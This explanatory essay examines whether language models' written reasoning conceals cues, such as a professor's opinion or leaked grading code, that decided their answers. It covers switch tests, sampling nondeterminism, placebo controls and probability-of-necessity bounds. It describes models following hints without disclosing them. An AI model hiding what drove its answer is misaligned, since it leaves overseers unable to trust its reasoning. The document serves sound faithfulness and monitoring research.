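# Establishing that an unmentioned cue decided a language model's answer

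## What the claim says and how it is usually tested

Research on the faithfulness of language models' explanations examines whether the reasoning a model writes matches what produced its answer. In a common experiment, researchers add a cue to the prompt, something that points to one answer (many papers call it a hint). They then collect the cases where the model's answer moves to the cued option. The omission rate is the share of these cases in which the written reasoning doesn't disclose the cue. It can be read as the rate at which models conceal what decided their answers only if the cue did decide them, a condition readers easily overlook.

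### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For each new token, a neural network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop and the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw is. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a temperature near zero makes the sampler pick the most probable token almost every time. A run is one sampled response, including both the reasoning and the answer. Two runs on the same prompt can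 end in different answers, because one different token early on changes the input to every later step.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, either because the prompt tells them to think step by step or because their training rewarded it. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm will typically work out the hypotenuse (13), add the three sides and answer 30. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many people use them as one. Barez and colleagues had a model sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and it classified 217 as having central claims that depend on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual computation.

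### One changed answer

In an invented example, a model gets a multiple-choice question about a patient whose red blood cells are small and pale but normal in number. Option A is iron deficiency. Option B is thalassaemia trait, a mild inherited condition, and the other two options fit badly. The model reasons that iron deficiency is by far the most common cause of small, pale cells, and answers A. A researcher then adds a line above the same question to say that a professor of medicine favours B. This time the model answers B. In its reasoning, it writes that a normal red-cell count is more typical of the trait and does not mention the professor.

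Anyone who accuses the model of hiding the professor's influence makes two claims at once. One is causal: the cue was decisive, meaning that this run gave B and would not have given B without the professor's line. The other concerns the text: the chain of thought does not disclose the cue, so it contains no statement that the professor's opinion influenced the answer. (Merely mentioning the professor is weaker than disclosure, since a model can note the opinion and set it aside.)

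Judges can check whether the text mentions the professor's line by reading it, though they sometimes make mistakes. The researcher has to infer the causal claim from two runs, one without the line that ended in A and one with it that ended in B. But the argument from the red-cell count is a decent one, and a model that had never seen the line might have come up with it too.

### The switch test

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one set-up, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked the option in that position, and as Barez and colleagues recount, their written explanations never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong option, the models still argued for it in detail, and accuracy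 fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Turpin and colleagues also added text that explicitly suggested an answer. This text also shifted the models' answers, and their reasoning never mentioned it, according to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026).

A fall in accuracy describes many questions together. The test that grew out of this work passes judgment on answers one at a time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows what has become the usual procedure:

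1. Put the question to the model without the cue and record the answer.
2. Put the same question with the cue and record the answer and the chain of thought.
3. Count the cue as having influenced the model if the answer changed and the new answer is the cued option. Such a pair of runs is a switch.
4. For switches only, have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the chain of thought discloses the cue.

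Young applied this to 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The 35,856 cued runs produced 10,276 switches. Each model answered each question only once without a cue, and that answer was the comparison for all six cues, so one unrepresentative answer could affect six verdicts.

Other studies vary the details. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, pick the cued option at random from those the model did not choose on its own, so any cued answer counts as a change. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, point the cue at the correct answer and label each example 1 if the model's answer changed to the cued one and 0 otherwise. They then train detectors to predict the label. These labels are the only ground truth the detectors learn from, so the detectors depend heavily on the inference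 from one pair of runs.

The judge's instructions can obscure how little of this bears on causation, because they contain causal questions that the judge answers from the text alone. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ask the judge whether the model suggests that it would have chosen a different option if not for the cue. Young asks whether the cue was "load-bearing" in the reasoning. A "no" means that the text reports no such influence. Step 3 must establish whether there was one.

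The procedure rests on an argument by contradiction. Suppose the chain of thought is complete, by which Barez and colleagues mean that it discloses every critical cause of the answer. In the run that ended in B, it doesn't mention the professor, so the professor was not a critical cause, and deleting the professor's line should leave the answer at B. But without that line the model answers A, so the chain of thought was incomplete.

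The argument is valid, but it works in only one direction. If the model had credited the professor, that would not show that the rest of its explanation was accurate. The argument's weak point is the premise that the model answers A without the professor's line. This must be true of the run that ended in B, but the researcher has only a separate run without the line, which may also differ in every draw the sampler made.

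Zaman and Srivastava dispute the conclusion instead. They argue that a model's computation is spread over a large network and that any prose account of it has to compress and select, so a missing cue may show only that the account is incomplete, not that it is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not verbalise every computation, but the two groups disagree about whether a summary may omit a cue that flips the answer. Omitting the cue seems hard to justify if the answer depended on it, but this reply also assumes that the cue was decisive.

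### What "decisive" means

Statisticians state claims of this kind with potential outcomes, an idea that *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural field trials in 1923. Each unit has one outcome under treatment and one without it, and an observer only ever sees one of the two. Here the unit is a run and the treatment is the cue. Let Y1 be 1 if the run gives the cued answer with the cue in the prompt, and 0 if it gives any other. Let Y0 be the same for that same run without the cue. Then:

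the cue was decisive for the run if Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0.

The run that ended in B had the professor's line in its prompt, so we observe Y1 = 1 but not Y0.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses this definition for lawsuits in which a court has to decide whether a drug caused a particular patient's illness. It gives the example of Ann, who has a headache and knows that in a trial 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Those percentages are enough for her to decide whether to take an aspirin. If she has already taken one and recovered, they are not enough to tell her whether the aspirin was the cause, since she may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway. A researcher who claims that a model omitted the cue behind its answer is in the same position as Ann after she recovers, because the answer has already been given and its cause is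 in dispute.

Dawid and colleagues also insist that the question is precise only once someone specifies what would have replaced the exposure. Ann might have taken no aspirin, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. Similarly, "without the professor's line" could mean a prompt with the line deleted, one where the professor expresses no opinion, or one where the professor favours C. Young's uncued runs have no added line, so a switch in the answer between uncued and cued runs could come from the mere presence of an extra sentence.

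Sampling adds another difficulty, because it is unclear what "the same run" means under a different prompt. Chatzi and colleagues point out that ordinary sampling specifies how probable each token is, but not which token the sampler would have drawn had the probabilities been different. Reusing the random seed is not enough when the two inputs differ in length. They instead model the randomness explicitly. At each position, every token t gets its own random number u(t), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of log d(t) + u(t), where d(t) is the token's probability. This reproduces the ordinary probabilities exactly and lets a researcher keep the random numbers, change the prompt and replay the run.

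*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this replay to produce altered versions of student writing, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes an existing text and infers random numbers that could have produced it. The replay gives Y0 a definite value, but that value is partly a matter of convention because, as Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge, other sampling mechanisms with the same probabilities would give different counterfactual texts.

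Sampling at temperature zero involves no random draw, so if the computation repeats exactly, one run without the line gives Y0 for the prompt with the line deleted. Young samples at temperature zero, as do Chua and Evans. However, repeats are not always exact, and harmless changes of wording can also change an answer. Chua and Evans estimate that these two effects together affect about 1% to 5% of cases.

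Asking whether the cue decided this run is narrower than asking whether it raises the rate of B on this question. A researcher can answer the broader question by sampling enough runs with and without the cue and comparing how often each set gives the cued answer. The rate without the cue is the base rate, p0, the rate with it is the cued rate, p1, and the difference p1 − p0 is the total effect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores disclosure at this level, question by question, against the smallest share of cued answers that the cue must account for.

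The average effect over a dataset is broader still, and it can differ greatly from the effect on single answers. Before any special training to exploit cues, the maths model that Ferreira and colleagues had taught to write explicit reasoning solved 61.9% of problems without a cue and 58.7% when the prompt suggested the correct answer. On commonsense questions, the corresponding model's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 86.4%. Because the cue was the correct answer, these accuracies are also base and cued rates. Despite the small fall on the maths problems, the cue may have decided some answers there, leading the model to the correct answer on some problems and away from it on others. The 23.5-point gain on the commonsense questions does not show which answers the cue decided. A claim that one particular chain of thought left out a deciding cue needs evidence about that single answer, which averages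 do not supply.

### Why a decisive omission is not yet a lie

Even if Y0 was 0, so that the professor's line decided the answer and the model left it out, that alone would not make the omission a lie. On the most common definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar must state something they believe to be false, which rules out lying by omission. The philosopher Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise separates lying from deception, which is roughly intentionally causing a false belief, and separates both from withholding information. But *lying and omissions*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Lying* (2018), holds that silence may be a lie where the context makes it a form of communication, and that a half-truth can be as misleading as a falsehood. On that view, whether the model's omission is a lie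 depends largely on what readers may expect of a chain of thought, and an instruction to think step by step is not obviously a request to list every influence.

Deception also depends on a model's internal state. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it for language models as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) count withheld information as deceptive only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that whether language models can meet such conditions is still disputed, because internal intent is hard to establish.

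To report the cue in the blood-cell case, the model would have to represent, in some form, that the professor had influenced its answer, and it may not. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally the model combined something like a lookup table with features that do addition, but when a user asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits the way schoolchildren do. It had no evident reason to hide its method, and more likely gave the usual account of addition because it had no access to the method it had used. A cue's influence may be just as hard to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned, in which case no single step of the reasoning would depend on the professor.

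There is some evidence on the other side. Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers on their models' internal activations, which detected reliance on the cue more consistently than any other monitor they tried. So some trace of the influence exists inside the network. But a classifier trained on labelled examples may find a trace that the model cannot put into words, and the labels here came from the switch test.

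The question of whether the model lied arises only once the cue is shown to have decided the answer, and a switch in the answer can be misleading evidence of that. The model's answers may vary from run to run, so this run might have ended in B even without the professor's line. The red-cell count may also have been enough for B by itself, in which case deleting the professor's line would have changed nothing, even though the line also influenced the model. And a study that keeps only changed answers will include some that changed by chance along with those the cue changed.

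## Answers that change by chance

In the blood-cell example, a model that answers B on three runs in ten, with or without the professor's line, would often answer A without the line and B with it. An answer can change between two runs for three reasons unrelated to what the cue says. The sampler draws tokens at random, the computed probabilities can vary slightly even at temperature zero, and any edit to the prompt may change the answer, even one that favours no option.

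Repeated runs of the uncued prompt measure the combined effect of random draws and varying computation, because the prompt stays the same. To measure the reaction to edits, researchers need a placebo cue, which is text of about the same length as the real cue, in the same place, that points to no answer. A placebo run is also a fresh run, so its answer can change for any of the three reasons. Subtracting the rate of change in plain repeats from the rate of change with the placebo gives the part that comes from editing the prompt.

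### Two runs and a useless cue

Take one question with base rate p0 and cued rate p1. A switch needs an uncued run that misses the cued answer, which has probability 1 − p0, and a cued run that gives it, which has probability p1. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply:

chance of a switch = (1 − p0) × p1

Suppose a cue does nothing, and the model picks the cued option on 30% of runs with or without it. The total effect is zero, yet 21% of pairs (0.7 × 0.3) are switches, in which the model picks that option only on the run with the cue. For a useless cue, this figure peaks at 25%, when the model picks the cued option half the time. It falls to about 2% when the model picks the option on 2% of runs. Chance switches therefore come mostly from questions where the model's answer varies between runs.

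In another 21% of pairs, the uncued run gives the cued answer and the cued run doesn't. The usual procedure discards these pairs, but they are useful for measuring the total effect. The rate of changes to the cued answer minus the rate of changes away from it is (1 − p0)p1 − p0(1 − p1) = p1 − p0, which is the total effect and would be zero here.

When a study pools many questions, chance switches distort the omission rate as well as the number of switches. Suppose a cue strongly affects the answers to 20 of 100 questions and doesn't affect the other 80. The model discloses the cue in 70% of switches on the first 20 questions and in none of the switches on the rest.

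| | Responsive questions | Unresponsive questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Base rate p0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | |
| Cued rate p1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Expected switches | 17.1 | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| Switches that disclose the cue | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Omission rate | 30% | 100% | 60% |

The measured omission rate is 60%, twice the rate on the questions where the cue has an effect. The cue did not cause the 12.8 silent switches on the unresponsive questions, so a chain of thought that attributed them to the cue would have been wrong.

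The distortion gets worse as models become harder to sway. With five responsive questions instead of twenty and 95 unresponsive ones, the expected number of switches is 4.3 on the responsive questions and 15.2 on the unresponsive ones, and the measured omission rate rises to 85%. The model still discloses the cue in 70% of the switches on responsive questions, as before. Someone comparing an older model with a newer one that follows fewer cues could wrongly conclude that the newer model is less likely to disclose the cues it follows.

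### Why temperature zero is not enough

Sampling at temperature zero removes the random draw, but it also hides how close the model was to giving a different answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audit a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user pushes back. They take 20 samples per question at temperature 0.7. They point out that if a model gives in on 20% of draws, its most likely response is still to hold its answer, so a single run at temperature zero would show no sycophancy. Similarly, a cue study that records one uncued answer at temperature zero can't show whether the model strongly favored A or only slightly favored it over B.

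Even at temperature zero, a model may not repeat its answer. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round, and a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language model servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot see or control. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model outputs.

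Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 responses were the same.

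A fixed random seed controls the sampler's draws but doesn't solve the rounding problem, which requires software whose results don't depend on the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, caching, in which a server reuses stored work on the opening of a prompt. Its experiments sent every request alone to keep other users' requests from affecting the results. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Caching might also affect cued and uncued runs differently. If the cue comes after the question, both prompts open with the same text, and the server may reuse stored work for one run but not the other.

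How much this matters depends on the token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that their variation across several kinds of hardware and batch sizes was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A short answer with a probability near 1 is therefore fairly unlikely to change. The risk is higher for the models whose reasoning most needs checking, because a long chain of thought has many more places where two tokens are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

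The switch test depends on the model giving the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. A proof by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, relies on the same assumption. Their method deletes from the prompt whatever the model's explanation doesn't credit and then asks the question again. They prove that in every switch that remains, the explanation discloses the hint. If an explanation leaves the hint out, the method deletes the hint, which makes the prompt identical to the uncued one. A deterministic model then returns to its uncued answer, so the pair is no longer a switch. Luo and colleagues state determinism as an assumption. If the computation varies, the model may give the hinted answer again with no hint in the prompt.

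### Placebo cues

Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can change its answer when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction on how to format the answer from the user's objection into the original question, and used the same fabricated arguments in both versions. On 36 questions that both models answered correctly without an objection, the move raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 percentage points and lowered it for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two positions. Since the same edit can push two models in opposite directions, a placebo rate from one model is a poor guide to another.

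Their experiment also included a placebo, a filler sentence of matched length that gives no instruction. For their control, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replay a conversation in which the user pushes back on the model's answer and compare it with a copy that lacks only the line of pushback. In about 760,000 replays on eleven models, some answers often changed without any pushback. Claude Haiku 4.5's background rate of change reached 26% on some of the arithmetic problems, and anyone who simply counted changed answers would have attributed all of those changes to the user.

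With a deletion control, the cue's measured effect includes any effect of having an extra sentence in the prompt. A placebo is the better comparison for testing whether the professor's opinion swayed the model, because it keeps a sentence in place but removes the opinion.

In one variation, Huang and Zhang put into the conversation an answer that the model gives in only a minority of its own samples. Under a fairly confident opposing opinion, nine of the ten models they compared moved back towards the majority answer by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points, almost regardless of what the user's line said. Most of that movement is a return to the model's usual answer and has little to do with deference. The same thing can mislead a cue study. If the only uncued run happens to give a rare answer and the cue points to the usual one, the model's return to its usual answer looks like a switch caused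 by the cue.

### An early check for background changes

In January 2025, Chua and Evans were early to measure changes of this kind along with how often models disclosed the cue's influence. They added seven kinds of cue to questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and compared three reasoning models with seven models that had no special training in long reasoning. One cue said that a Stanford professor thought a particular option was correct. When this cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, disclosed the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model.

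As a placebo, they put the words "Please answer this question:" before the prompt. Their background estimate of 1% to 5% comes from this test, compared with 10% to 30% for most cues in the reasoning models. In the appendix, the figures for each model range from 1.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3, with margins of error between one and two points. R1's rate was 1.3%.

These figures allow a rough check of the 59% and 7% disclosure rates. R1 switched to the professor's option on 18.7% of eligible questions and V3 on 15.3%. In the worst case, every background change landed on the professor's option and none of those runs disclosed the cue. Chance would then account for 7% of R1's switches and 27% of V3's, and excluding those switches would raise the disclosure rates to about 64% and 9%. Background changes of this size therefore can't explain the gap between the two models.

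Other results in the same study are much less secure. One cue was an answer the researchers had inserted into the model's earlier turn. Gemini's reasoning model switched to that answer on only 2.2% of questions, against a background rate of 1.4%. It never disclosed the cue, but the cue may have caused hardly any of the switches. When the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen's reasoning model switched on 7.2% of questions, against a background rate of 4.0%, so its 2.4% disclosure rate is also hard to interpret. The placebo was only four words long, while some cues were long arguments or sets of worked examples, which might disturb an answer more.

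Chua and Evans also checked whether models credited the cue when their answers had not switched. If researchers examined only the switches, a model that credited the professor in every response would have a perfect disclosure rate. Chua and Evans calculated precision, the share of responses crediting the cue in which the answer had actually switched. For R1 and the professor cue, it was 63%. They combined precision with the disclosure rate in an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two), which came to 61%. If R1 had made the same proportion of disclosures at random across all its responses, the score would have been 23%. Gemini's reasoning model disclosed the professor in 68% of switches, but its precision was only 24%, so in about three-quarters of the responses that credited the professor, the answer had not switched.

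The reasoning models clearly beat the random baseline on every cue except the inserted answer and "Are you sure?", which is good evidence that their disclosures follow real influence to some degree. But it is little evidence about the switches they didn't disclose, because a chance switch with no disclosure lowers the disclosure rate without changing precision. Even if a model had perfect precision, most of its omissions could be chance switches.

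### Spreading chance switches evenly

Some studies correct for chance without running a placebo. Luo and colleagues use a score from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested whether reasoning models disclose hints. The score is the disclosure rate among switches divided by a factor α that allows for answers flipped by chance, capped at 1. According to a replication from August 2026, this correction assumes that switches unrelated to the cue are spread evenly across the options.

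Under that assumption, α takes only a few steps to derive. Let a question have k options. The uncued run picks one of them and the cue points to another, which leaves k − 2. Let p be the rate at which cued runs switch to the cued option and q the rate at which they switch to any of the k − 2 others. The cue doesn't point to those others, so count all of q as chance. If chance is even, each of them receives q/(k − 2), and the cued option receives the same amount by chance. As a share of all switches to the cued option, that is q/((k − 2)p), and the rest is due to the cue:

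α = 1 − q / ((k − 2) p)

Suppose a question has four options, and a model switches from its original answer to the cued answer with probability p = 0.20 and to either of the two other options with probability q = 0.04. Each of those two options then receives 0.02. If chance switches are equally likely to land on the cued answer, they account for 0.02 of the 0.20, and the cue accounts for the remaining 90% (α). Dividing a measured disclosure rate of 45% by α gives a corrected rate of 50%. This correction also assumes that the model never discloses the cue when it switches by chance, which seems reasonable, although a model can credit a cue that made no difference.

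Assuming that chance changes spread evenly across the other options is a decent approximation when the uncued answer was right and the researcher picks the cued option at random from the wrong ones. Models choose some wrong options more often than others, but the random choice averages this out over many questions. If the uncued answer was wrong and the cue points to another wrong option, chance changes tend to go to the right answer, which inflates q and makes the correction too large. The correction can also be too small, because some runs that would have changed to a third option by chance may instead follow a strong cue, which lowers q below its chance level.

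*CRoS* (2026), a paper on making written reasoning more faithful, designs its test so that answers are less likely to match the hint by chance. It uses only hints that suggest wrong answers and keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. The questions are open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. The model could still make a common mistake that happens to match it, but this is much less of a concern than the one-in-four chance of a match when guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question. The test can't measure the effect of hints that help the model.

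### When the cue is correct

The even spread is a bad assumption for correct cues. A correct cue can produce a switch only on a question that the model got wrong without it. If the model can solve the question, a second attempt is much more likely to give the right answer, which is the one the cue points to, than either of the remaining wrong ones.

Take the same numbers as before: four options, p = 0.20 and q = 0.04. The formula still gives 90%. But suppose that when researchers rerun these questions without the cue, the model reaches the right answer 15% of the time. If the cue leaves those recoveries in place, they make up 0.15 of the 0.20, and the cue's share is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. (Answer rates can also bound this share without any assumption about how chance switches spread.)

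This error also distorts the disclosure rate. If the model discloses the cue in 20% of the switches, dividing by 0.9 gives a corrected rate of 22%, which suggests that the model usually conceals the cue, while dividing by 0.25 gives 80%.

Experiments show that recoveries like this are common. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected examples of unfaithful reasoning to test detectors in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They took maths problems a model had got wrong, added a remark in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer, and kept the runs in which the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. This gave them 185 examples from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B, all sampled at temperature 0.7.

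They then reran the problems without the hint. Llama solved 59% of its 185 problems on a single rerun. It failed only 47 of them on two reruns in a row, and Qwen failed only 20 of its 70. Fresh runs matter because measuring an effect on the runs used to select it exaggerates the effect (the winner's curse).

If Llama had had the same 59% chance of solving each problem, it would have failed about 17% of them twice. It actually failed 25% twice, so the set probably mixes problems that Llama can often solve with others that it nearly always gets wrong. The hint may have contributed nothing on the problems Llama can often solve. Angdembay and colleagues describe their labels as a record of what changed between two samples, and they don't claim that the model was unable to solve the problem alone.

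### A replication on thirty models

The August 2026 replication tested the effect of such recoveries on disclosure rates. It repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six reasoning models with public weights. Anthropic had reported in several system cards, the documents that accompany its model releases, that its recent models followed hints too rarely for this kind of test to work. The replication found that all thirty models still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. A human designed the experiments and an automated research system ran them. The write-up gives its basic conclusions around an 85% chance of being accurate.

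The questions came from MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model saw every question in its sample with six different hints:

- a user's opinion
- an answer scripted into the model's own earlier turn
- a black square next to the right option in ten worked examples
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

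A question counted only if the model's uncued answer differed from the hinted option.

All thirty models disclosed the hint more often when the hint they followed was wrong than when it was right. The median gap on the corrected score was 34 points. This gap may reflect a tendency for models to present right answers as their own, but it could also come from models switching to the right answer by chance, because the even-spread correction fails on correct hints.

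The researchers reran questions that the models had got wrong without a hint, again without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the right answer about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. The researchers then sampled each question five times in total without a hint and dropped it if the model ever got it right, which removed about 41% of the data. After this, almost every model disclosed correct hints more often. The median gap shrank from 34 points to 19, but all thirty models still had one.

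Recoveries seem to explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The filter leaves in some chance switches, because a question that a model solves on 15% of runs would pass it about half the time. It also removes questions that the model solves only occasionally, and the hint may well have decided the answer on some of those. The samples were small even before filtering, when most models had only 14 to 63 MMLU questions and 11 to 83 GPQA questions on which a correct hint could produce a switch.

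Part of the remaining gap may come from the definition of disclosure, which required the judge to find that the reasoning both mentioned the hint and depended on it. A correct hint often sits beside a sound argument for the same answer, so it is hard to tell from the text whether the reasoning needed the hint. When the researchers counted bare mentions instead, with no filter for recoveries, the median gap was about 21 points. Some mentions of the hint may also have been lost because the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models expose only a summary of their reasoning.

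### The DeepSeek-R1 figures and the choice of judge

In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They suspected the company hosting the model, but when they ran some of the same questions through a second provider, the results agreed within noise. They also tried temperature zero on the first provider, to match the original study. The outputs varied a great deal from run to run, so using the original temperature would not have made the answers repeatable.

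R1 also appeared to disclose hints far more often than in the original study, probably partly because of the judge. When Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the measured disclosure rate was considerably lower than with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, and close to the published figure. There are no ground-truth labels to show which judge is right. The replication also used new judge instructions, because Chen and colleagues had not published their exact wording.

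Two of the disagreements show why the judging is hard. In one, about a patient who refuses insulin, the leaked grading code pointed to option B. R1 repeatedly argued for option C but kept returning to the code, and finally answered B. Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because R1's reasoning had favoured C until it deferred to the code. Claude 3 Opus didn't, because R1 had argued against using the code. In the other, R1 worked out the answer to a contract-law question from the relevant legal rule and noted that the metadata confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as disclosure, but Opus 4.8 did not, on the ground that R1 would have reached the answer anyway.

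In the contract case, the judges disagreed about what R1 would have answered without the hint. Rerunning the prompt without it can provide evidence on this, and reading one transcript more closely is no substitute. The replication's R1 figures closely matched Young's, but Young also found that disclosure rates depend heavily on the scoring method. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, the disclosure rate was 53.9% with a Claude Sonnet judge and 97.3% with an automated scoring pipeline.

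## What answer rates can show about a single answer

Running a prompt many times with and without the cue gives good estimates of the base rate and the cued rate. Suppose that on the blood-cell question the model answers B in 30% of runs without the professor's line and in 60% of runs with it. Out of 100 runs with the line, 60 end in B, but only 30 would have done so without it, so the line must have decided at least 30 of the 60 answers. The rates don't show which ones. A run that argues from the red-cell count and never mentions the professor may be one of them, or it may be one that would have ended in B anyway.

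Half is also only a minimum. In some runs, the professor's line might lead the model away from B, perhaps because the line looks like a trick. The line must then have switched more than 30 other runs to B to bring the total up to 60. The table shows the two extremes.

| What the run would give | Runs if the line never puts the model off B | Runs if it does so as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| B with or without the line | 30 | 0 |
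| B only with the line | 30 | 60 |
| B only without the line | 0 | 30 |
| Never B | 40 | 10 |

The line decided half of the B answers in one column and all of them in the other. Both columns have 30 B answers without the line and 60 with it, so collecting more runs would not show which column is correct.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), define the probability of necessity as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, given that both did occur. For a cued answer, that is the probability that the cue was decisive:

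PN = P(Y0 = 0, given that Y1 = 1)

Tian and Pearl treat the shares of the different types of case as unknowns and search for the smallest and largest PN that fit the observed rates. When no outside factor influences both who receives the cause and what happens to them, the limits are:

max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

A cue experiment meets this condition because the researcher decides which prompts contain the cue. The lower limit is the attributable share, R. The upper limit depends on how many runs the cue could have changed. The cue can be decisive only in runs that would otherwise have missed the cued answer, which make up 1 − p0 of all runs. If p1 is larger than 1 − p0, some of the cued answers must come from runs that would have given that answer without the cue.

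| Base rate p0 | Cued rate p1 | Smallest share of cued answers the cue decided | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 90% | 67% | 78% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Rates can also show that a cue probably didn't decide a given answer. If the model picks the cued option in 60% of runs without the cue and 90% with it, more than half of the cued answers would have been the same without the cue. If the two rates are equal, the cue may have had no effect, or it may have switched, say, 30 runs in 100 to the cued option and another 30 away from it.

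The lower limit passes one half when the cue more than doubles the rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubled risk as their test of legal responsibility when a claimant must show that the cause was more probable than not. They call the test conservative because a cause that doesn't double the risk may still be responsible for most of the cases. The professor's line exactly doubles the rate of B, so its lower limit is exactly one half.

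A switch does not narrow these limits once a researcher knows the rates for the question. The uncued run that ended in A is a separate draw, so it gives no information about what the run that ended in B would have done without the cue. On this question, the cue was decisive in between 50% and 100% of switches, the same range as for all cued answers.

Other kinds of data can narrow the range, sometimes greatly. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug that raised the death rate in a randomised trial from 14 per thousand to 16. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug caused a particular user's death could be as low as 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug. Two per thousand of them die, compared with 28 per thousand of those who avoid it. Patients who avoid the drug and die therefore make up 14 per thousand of all patients. The trial's untreated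 group had the same death rate, so 14 per thousand is also the share of all patients who would die if nobody took the drug. This means that none of the users who died would have died without the drug, so it caused all of their deaths.

In a cue study the researcher assigns the cue, so there is no such free choice to learn from, but splitting the data by question can still help. Suppose the cue raises the rate of the cued answer from 0% to 60% on half of a study's questions, while on the other half the rate is 60% with or without it. The pooled rates are 30% without the cue and 60% with it, which imply that the cue decided between 50% and 100% of the cued answers. On the questions with a base rate of zero, the cue decided every cued answer. On the questions where the rate stayed at 60%, it decided at most two-thirds. The range for the whole study therefore shrinks to between 50% and 83%. The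 researcher can also identify particular answers that the cue certainly decided, and these make up half of all the cued answers.

### Cues that put a model off

Tian and Pearl use the term monotonicity for the assumption that a cause never prevents its effect. In a cue study, this means that every run that would have given the cued answer without the cue still gives it with the cue. The cue decided the remaining cued answers, and if the assumption holds, their share is exactly R.

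Every run that the cue puts off raises the true share above R. If b is the proportion of runs it puts off, then:

PN = (p1 − p0 + b)/p1

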